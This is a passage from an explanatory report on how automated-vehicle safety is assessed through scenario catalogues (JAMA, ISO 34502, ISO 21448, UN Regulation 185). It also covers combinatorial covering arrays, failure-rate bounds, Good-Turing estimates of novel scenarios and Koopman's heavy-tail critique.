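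*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that does some of its slow reasoning before an emergency. During normal operation, a model identifies possible safe places and predicts what could go wrong. After an alarm, the system only has to plan a route that avoids areas it classifies as unsafe. This saves time when a late answer would be useless, and engineers don't have to write every fallback in advance.

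But choosing a fallback also requires a learned system to judge an unfamiliar situation. AESOP's planner can guarantee that a drone will reach the field the language model picked, but not that the field is empty. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that further study is needed on whether the model picks the right fallback.

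## Safety assurance by testing scenarios and their combinations

Before deploying an automated vehicle, a manufacturer has to show that it is safe enough for the road, and much of the evidence comes from testing scenarios. A scenario is a short piece of driving, such as a car cutting in from the left while the automated vehicle keeps to its lane. Engineers pick scenarios from a catalogue and run them in simulators, on test tracks and on public roads. They then use the results to judge how safe the vehicle would be in situations they haven't tested, assuming that these new situations are made of familiar parts.

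### A finite list of disturbances

ISO 34502, which Japan proposed, is the main international standard for this kind of testing. It gives guidance on using scenarios to evaluate safety while a system is in development, and it applies to limited-access highways (ISO, 2022). Three of its annexes cover critical scenarios related to traffic, perception and vehicle control. A framework from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) uses the same three groups. The latest version, *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (JAMA, 2026), also covers ordinary roads and explains the reasoning behind the groups.

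JAMA starts from the weaknesses of two other methods. Driving enormous distances gives only a probability, and the test cars may never meet some factor that matters. A catalogue built from recorded traffic and accidents has the same weakness, because its coverage depends on how much data somebody has collected. Listing every possible environment is also unrealistic, since the combinations of weather and traffic are effectively infinite. JAMA therefore classifies what can go wrong at each stage of driving:

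- A perception disturbance stops the sensors from detecting something correctly, as when low sun blinds a camera.
- A traffic disturbance is a hazardous arrangement of the road and the other people using it, such as a car cutting in.
- A vehicle-dynamics disturbance makes the car hard to control even though it has perceived the scene and decided correctly. Ice and crosswinds are examples.

According to JAMA, this produces a finite and systematically comprehensive set of scenarios. For traffic between vehicles, the framework combines four types of road, three manoeuvres by the automated vehicle and three groups of behaviour by another vehicle. Leaving out the impossible combinations gives 58 scenarios. Pedestrians add only eight more. Each scenario is described in words. Testers then add ranges for speeds and distances and choose specific values, so the 58 scenarios can lead to many thousands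 of tests.

The framework similarly narrows the set of sensor problems to test. Rain matters to a car because it weakens sensor signals and makes the road slippery, so JAMA wants to test those physical effects. When several causes act through the same mechanism, JAMA treats them as interchangeable. Testers can pick one, provided its range is at least as severe as anything expected in the operational design domain.

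Physics can justify this decomposition for the signal that reaches a radar receiver, but a learned vision network may respond differently to effects that are physically equal. If its training images included plenty of fog but very few dirty lenses, it might handle fog and fail on a dirty lens, even when both reduce contrast by the same amount.

JAMA doesn't assume that the three groups are independent. Testers begin with a traffic scenario and add perception or vehicle-dynamics disturbances to it. The car must still avoid any collision that a competent and careful human driver could avoid. This could catch failures like the rainy night in the first section, but only if testers combine rain and darkness.

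The catalogue has gaps, some of which JAMA acknowledges. Its matrix of 58 scenarios covers interactions between two vehicles. For more complex events, JAMA suggests sequences, such as a car ahead braking, the automated vehicle swerving, and a third car moving into the same gap. The French study *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems* found that the scenarios in EU rules also centre on two actors, and added vehicles that hide somebody or block a manoeuvre. In the Santa Monica case, an SUV hid the child who ran out from behind it.

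JAMA leaves other gaps deliberately. It evaluates only events that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and it excludes "unexpected extreme environments", giving flooding as an example. The flooded road in San Antonio could therefore fall outside the evaluation. A lorry whose load looks likely to fall would also fall outside it, because JAMA leaves manufacturers to compete on anticipating such dangers.

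The level of detail is a choice too. JAMA says that dividing pedestrian behaviour too finely "would hinder demonstration of completeness". A short list is easier to complete, but each entry then covers situations that may need different responses. In the matrix, a rolling roadblock is a slow, swerving vehicle ahead. A car that overtook it on the shoulder without hitting anyone would pass a test of collision avoidance. (JAMA does include obedience to traffic rules in its scope, but under normal driving.)

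JAMA checks its list against accident data from Germany, the United States and Japan. This is good evidence that the list covers the ways people crash. But automated vehicles can also fail in ways that accident records of human drivers would barely include, such as stopping at a dark traffic light to wait for a remote worker's confirmation.

### Hazards that nobody has listed

A camera can work exactly as designed and still miss a white lorry against a bright sky. ISO 21448, the 2022 standard on "safety of the intended functionality", deals with hazards like this, in which nothing has broken. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them.

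| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | redesign the system or restrict its use, then test again | keep evidence that the system handles them |
| Unknown | search for them, and show that the remaining risk is acceptably low | no action needed |

Engineers address known hazards through analysis and targeted tests. To find unknown ones, they can run randomised simulations, drive long distances, and study data from vehicles in use. Each discovery moves a scenario from the bottom row to the top one, where engineers can fix the problem. The manufacturer sets a target for the remaining risk and argues that the system meets it. The standard doesn't require proof that no unknown hazards remain, which nobody could give.

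A new combination of known parts is hard to place in this table because the combination itself may be unknown. An engineer's list might include both "standing water" and "fast road", with a good test for each, though nobody has examined the two together. ISO 21448 gives engineers a reason to look for such combinations, but they still have to decide which of millions to try.

### What the UN regulation asks for

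UN Regulation No. 185, which governments voted on in June 2026, will set conditions for approving vehicles with automated driving systems. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers will need audited safety management systems covering a vehicle's whole life, and that their test environments, including simulators, must meet strict credibility criteria. The January draft required automated driving systems to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

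The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying treaty object. The United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so in a notice dated 30 July 2026. The United States works under a different treaty, which has a parallel global rule. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country then decides through its own process how much of that rule to adopt, so the UN vote alone doesn't change what Waymo has to show in California.

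Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the paragraphs that matter most here. (Foretellix sells software for measuring test coverage, so it benefits if manufacturers take these paragraphs seriously.) The main requirements are:

- The manufacturer must describe how it identifies and generates scenarios for normal driving, critical situations and system failures.
- It must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" it uses to decide that its tests reasonably cover the operational design domain and its boundaries.
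- Assessors must check that simulation, track and road tests together provide enough coverage to support the safety case.

Foretellix is right that a total distance is not enough without an account of the situations the car encountered. But it goes too far in concluding that miles driven are not evidence, because road tests count towards the combined coverage.

There is no common numerical threshold for "reasonable coverage". None of the quoted paragraphs requires pairwise coverage, for instance, and Foretellix itself expects methods and targets to vary between manufacturers. Two companies could therefore report 95% coverage of similar roads and mean very different things. This flexibility is intentional, as the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe rules that rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with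 pass marks.

Much then depends on how demanding the assessors are. In April 2026, the engineering society SAE proposed letting assessors name scenarios missing from a manufacturer's evidence and ask for tests of them (SAE's *ADS* (2026)). This would be particularly useful for new combinations, since the manufacturer probably had its own list of scenarios in mind when training its system as well as when testing it. A proposal in the European Commission's *ADS* (2026) would let assessors use the safety case when choosing scenarios for their confirmatory tests, some of which could be virtual.

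Regulators are also reconsidering how the rules apply to end-to-end systems, in which a single model does everything from perception to decisions. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises a Japanese paper from October 2026 that lists the difficulties of seeing how the model makes decisions, reproducing its behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. Testers can still fog the camera or make another car cut in, but they may no longer be able to test perception and decision-making separately, which would remove an important kind of evidence about the parts.

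### How 28 tests can cover every pair

Software engineers can use covering arrays to choose systematically which combinations to test. If a car's situation varies along ten factors with four values each, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. A covering array is a much smaller set of tests that includes every combination of values for any two factors, or any three, depending on the strength the engineer chooses.

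For pairs, there are 45 ways to choose two of the ten factors and 16 pairs of values for each, which makes 720 pairs. One test covers 45 of them at once, so at least 16 tests are necessary. The following construction needs 28:

1. Take five of the factors. A standard arrangement of 16 tests covers every pair of values among them.
2. Give each of the other five factors a partner among the first five, and let it copy its partner's value in all 16 tests. This covers every pair except unequal values of two partners.
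3. Add 12 tests, one for each ordered pair of different values. In each, the first five factors all take one value and their partners all take the other.

This array needs only 28 tests instead of a million. Computer searches have found slightly smaller arrays, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes tables of arrays of roughly this size. But the number of tests is this low because they leave out most larger combinations. The ten factors have 7,680 triples of values, and each test covers 120, so 28 tests can cover at most 44% of them.

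Pairwise testing is therefore a reasonable choice only if most failures need no more than two factors. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) tested this in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* by using reports of faults in ordinary software to count how many conditions had to occur together to trigger each one. The table gives the share of faults that needed no more than the stated number of conditions.

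| Conditions needed | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% |
| up to 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% |
| up to 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% |
| up to 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| up to 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Tests of single conditions would have missed most of the browser's faults, and pairwise tests would have missed 30% of the server's. But no fault required more than six conditions to trigger it. If that held for every fault in a program, testing all combinations of six conditions would find every fault that exhaustive testing would, at least when each input has only a few possible values.

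The evidence has a bias that is hard to remove because researchers can count only the faults that somebody has found, and a fault that occurs only when nine conditions combine may stay hidden for the life of the product. The percentages also don't reflect how much harm each fault does.

### Do learned models fail in the same way?

Ordinary software probably behaves like this because of how people write it. A programmer writes conditions such as "if the door is open and the motor is running", and few of these involve more than two or three variables. A fault in the branch of code that such a condition controls appears whenever the condition holds, whatever else is going on. A neural network has no branches of this kind, and each output can depend a little on every input. Tiny changes spread over thousands of pixels can make an image classifier change its answer, and if each pixel counts as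 a factor, that failure involves thousands of factors.

The evidence is more encouraging for the larger factors that engineers choose, such as weather and road type. For the robot arm with 64 tasks, training on every pair worked about as well as training on every combination. Training on pairs also helped image-recognition networks on some datasets. But these experiments measured how pairs in training help a system learn, so they don't show that pairwise tests would find most of the remaining failures. The researchers had also chosen factors that mostly didn't interact.

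The robotaxi incidents also seem to support the idea, though people described them afterwards, and anyone explaining an accident looks for the few conditions that stand out. Deep water and a fast road are two factors, as are a freeway and a closed lane. An officer's instruction hidden by a lorry might make three. But "freeway plus cones" can't be the full set of conditions, because Waymo's cars drove past many cones correctly on the same days that some cars entered closed lanes.

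A failure can also require many factors when their effects simply add up. In the first section, rain and darkness together used up a car's 10 metres of spare stopping distance. Suppose instead that five conditions each use up 2.2 metres. Any four leave 1.2 metres to spare, but with all five the car stops 1 metre too late. A test set that includes every pair, triple and group of four could miss this failure.

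Testers can catch this kind of failure by recording the margin instead of only pass or fail. Five tests would show that each condition reduces the margin by 2.2 metres, and testers could predict the crash by adding the reductions. This prediction is reliable only if the effects add when the conditions are combined.

To find out how many factors it takes to make a learned model fail, researchers would have to collect many failures, vary the conditions one at a time, and find the smallest set of conditions that reproduces each failure. They could do this in a simulator. Until manufacturers publish such results, the figures from Kuhn and colleagues are a reason to test pairs and triples, but a regulator can't use them to determine what share of a driving network's failures those tests would find.

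### What failure-free tests can show

Three short calculations help to show what a test programme has established. The first separates scenarios whose combination occurred in training or testing from new combinations. Let q be the share of new combinations on the road, f_seen the failure rate on seen combinations, and f_new the failure rate on new ones:

overall failure rate = (1 − q) × f_seen + q × f_new

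Suppose that one scenario in 1,000 is a new combination, and that the car fails in one of 100,000 seen scenarios and in 30% of new ones. Then

0.999 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.00000999 + 0.0003 ≈ 0.00031

New combinations make up only 0.1% of the driving but cause about 97% of the failures. The overall failure rate is 31 times the rate measured in tests on seen combinations. Halving f_seen would reduce the overall rate by less than 2%, while halving f_new would cut it almost in half. If the car failed in 1% of new combinations, seen and new combinations would cause about the same number of failures. The values are invented, but a failure rate of 30% on new combinations is modest compared with many of the results in earlier sections.

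The second calculation gives the failure rate that a run of successes can rule out. If a car's true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound, with 95% confidence, of about

p ≤ 3 / n

If 3,000 trials produce no failures, they support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The same rule shows why testing by distance alone requires so much driving. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles when Kalra and Paddock studied the problem for the RAND Corporation in 2016. To show that a self-driving car does no worse, a manufacturer would need 3 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles without a death. JAMA mentions a much larger estimate, 11 billion miles, for the harder task of showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers.

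Waymo's 4,488 vehicles could drive 275 million miles in about a year if each covered 170 miles a day. But JAMA points out that a change to the system means repeating the tests, and robotaxi companies update their software far more often than once a year. Near-crashes are more common than crashes, so they give results sooner. A European Commission study summarised by GlobalAutoRegs used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to check which measurements, such as the gap to the vehicle ahead, best separate crashes from normal driving.

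The bound also applies only to the mixture of scenarios in the trials. A manufacturer that runs 300,000 tests on seen combinations without a failure can claim that f_seen is below 0.00001, but the tests provide no evidence about f_new. Small variations on a single scenario don't count as independent trials, because a thousand runs in which a car cuts in at slightly different speeds may all succeed for the same reason.

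The third calculation estimates q itself. The mathematician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Take N recorded scenarios, sort them into types, and count the types that occur exactly once. Call that number n₁. Then

chance that the next scenario is of an unseen type ≈ n₁ / N

If 10,000 recordings include 10 types that occur only once, the chance that the next scenario is of a new type is about 0.001, the value of q used above. Each of those 10 types was new when it was recorded, and if many types have appeared only once, many others probably haven't appeared at all. The estimate applies only if the next scenario comes from the same roads and seasons as the recordings, so data from a summer in Phoenix gives no estimate for a winter in Boston.

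The estimate also depends on the list of types. If 10,000 recordings were sorted into JAMA's 58 headings, there might be no heading that occurs only once, and the estimate would be zero. If the same recordings were sorted by ten factors with four values each, 4,000 combinations might occur only once, and the estimate would be 40%. Neither estimate is wrong, but zero would be reassuring only if the right response were the same for everything under a heading, and the rolling roadblock shows that it sometimes isn't. Most of the ten factors usually don't affect the right response, so 40% would be less alarming than it seems.

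### Can a finite catalogue be enough?

JAMA argues that a finite catalogue can cover everything reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known argument against relying on such catalogues in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). The paper mainly criticises a process in which engineers drive until something goes wrong, fix it and drive on. This process may never achieve acceptable safety if the surprises on the road have a heavy tail, meaning that a great many very rare types together make up a large share of them.

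The table uses invented numbers to show the size of the effect. In both columns, a car starts with one dangerous surprise per million miles, and engineers permanently fix each type of surprise the first time it appears.

| | Few types | Many types |
|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 10 | 100,000 |
| Each type appears once in | 10 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises per million miles at the start | 1 | 1 |
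| Surprises per million miles after 30 million miles | 0.05 | 0.9997 |

In the left column, the engineers fix nearly everything. In the right column, they make about 30 successful fixes but the car is hardly any safer, and even a billion miles would remove only about 1% of the danger. The engineers could tell which column they were in from the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise would be of a new type. After 30 million miles, it would be about 5% in the left column and nearly 100% in the right.

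One reply, from JAMA's approach, is that many causes can share a few mechanisms. The 100,000 types might include mud, frost, a plastic bag and a squashed insect on the camera, and one test of a blocked lens could cover all four. JAMA also expects the catalogue to grow as manufacturers analyse incidents and make previously unforeseeable events foreseeable.

This reply is strongest for sensors and tyres, where physics limits what can happen, and weaker for situations the car has to interpret. A traffic light on the back of a truck, a police car that zigzags on purpose and a school bus with its stop arm out share no physical mechanism, and a camera captures all three clearly. Adding new types one by one doesn't answer Koopman either, because that is the process that makes so little progress in the right-hand column.

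Another reply is that a car doesn't need a separate response for each type of surprise, because one general rule can cover thousands of them. The car should avoid a sofa, a ladder or a dead deer in the road in much the same way, without having to identify them. This approach fails when the general rule is wrong for a particular case, as it was when the Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a person underneath it.

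Defenders of scenario testing can also argue that a car only has to be safer than a human driver. Human drivers meet the same rare situations and sometimes handle them badly. If unforeseen situations rarely lead to harm, a car could meet one every million miles and still be safer than a person. Waymo's low crash rates support this argument, though they don't show that its catalogue of scenarios is complete.

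Koopman still saw some use in testing. He thought that generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations would help, but that a vehicle must also cope with novelty and detect surprises, for which it needs monitors like those in the previous section. Whether driving has such a heavy tail is an empirical question. Companies with large fleets could estimate how often their surprises are of a new type, and publishing that figure each year would do more to settle the argument than another list of scenarios.

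### From tests of parts to claims about the whole

Tests of parts can support a claim about those parts under the conditions of the test. To say anything about combinations, a safety case needs a further argument that the parts don't interact, or that the tests include the interactions that matter. For some components, engineers can make that argument from the design. If the software that controls the headlights can't send anything to the brakes, tests of one needn't be repeated for every state of the other. (The two can still interact through the road, since poor lighting leaves less distance for braking.)

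For a learned policy, testing the claim directly is better. A manufacturer can list the factors, then test the car on a random sample of combinations held out of training. If the car handles 300 of them without a failure, f_new is probably below 1%. With q at 0.001, new combinations would then add at most 0.00001 to the overall failure rate, compared with 0.0003 in the earlier example.

The sample has to reflect how often each new combination occurs on the road, and the manufacturer can't count the same tests again after using their results to improve the system. Most of the testing would have to happen in simulation, where cars can meet dangerous combinations safely, so the claim also depends on how realistic the simulator is. The 1% is also an average. If one new combination in 1,000 is deadly, a random sample of 300 will miss it about three times in four. Engineers who suspect a particular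 interaction should test it deliberately, in addition to the random sample.

Neither method provides evidence about new parts or about factors missing from the list. A manufacturer can state this in its safety case and limit the claim to the conditions it has listed.

A restricted operational design domain makes the remaining claim easier to support. If the car operates only in daylight, in dry weather and on one kind of road, three of the ten factors have a single value, and the 1,048,576 combinations fall to 16,384. In the first calculation, a restriction that cut q from 0.001 to 0.0001 would reduce the overall failure rate almost eightfold, even if the car drove no better.

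Some safety engineers consider tight limits unavoidable. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), from a British vehicle-testing company, says it would not be acceptable to test a system only in Greenwich and Coventry and then approve it for a route in Milton Keynes. It considers road layouts too varied for "go-anywhere" approvals to be practicable in the foreseeable future. This position in effect rejects the assumption that a new town's roads are only a rearrangement of roads the car has already handled.

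However, the restriction has to hold in practice. JAMA requires the car to detect whether it is inside its domain and to have a fallback for when it leaves. If rain starts mid-journey, a car approved only for dry weather has to reach a safe place in conditions that its tests left out. The UN regulation therefore calls for evidence about conditions at and beyond the boundaries. Even a car that never leaves an approved route will meet roadworks that weren't there when the assessors tested it.
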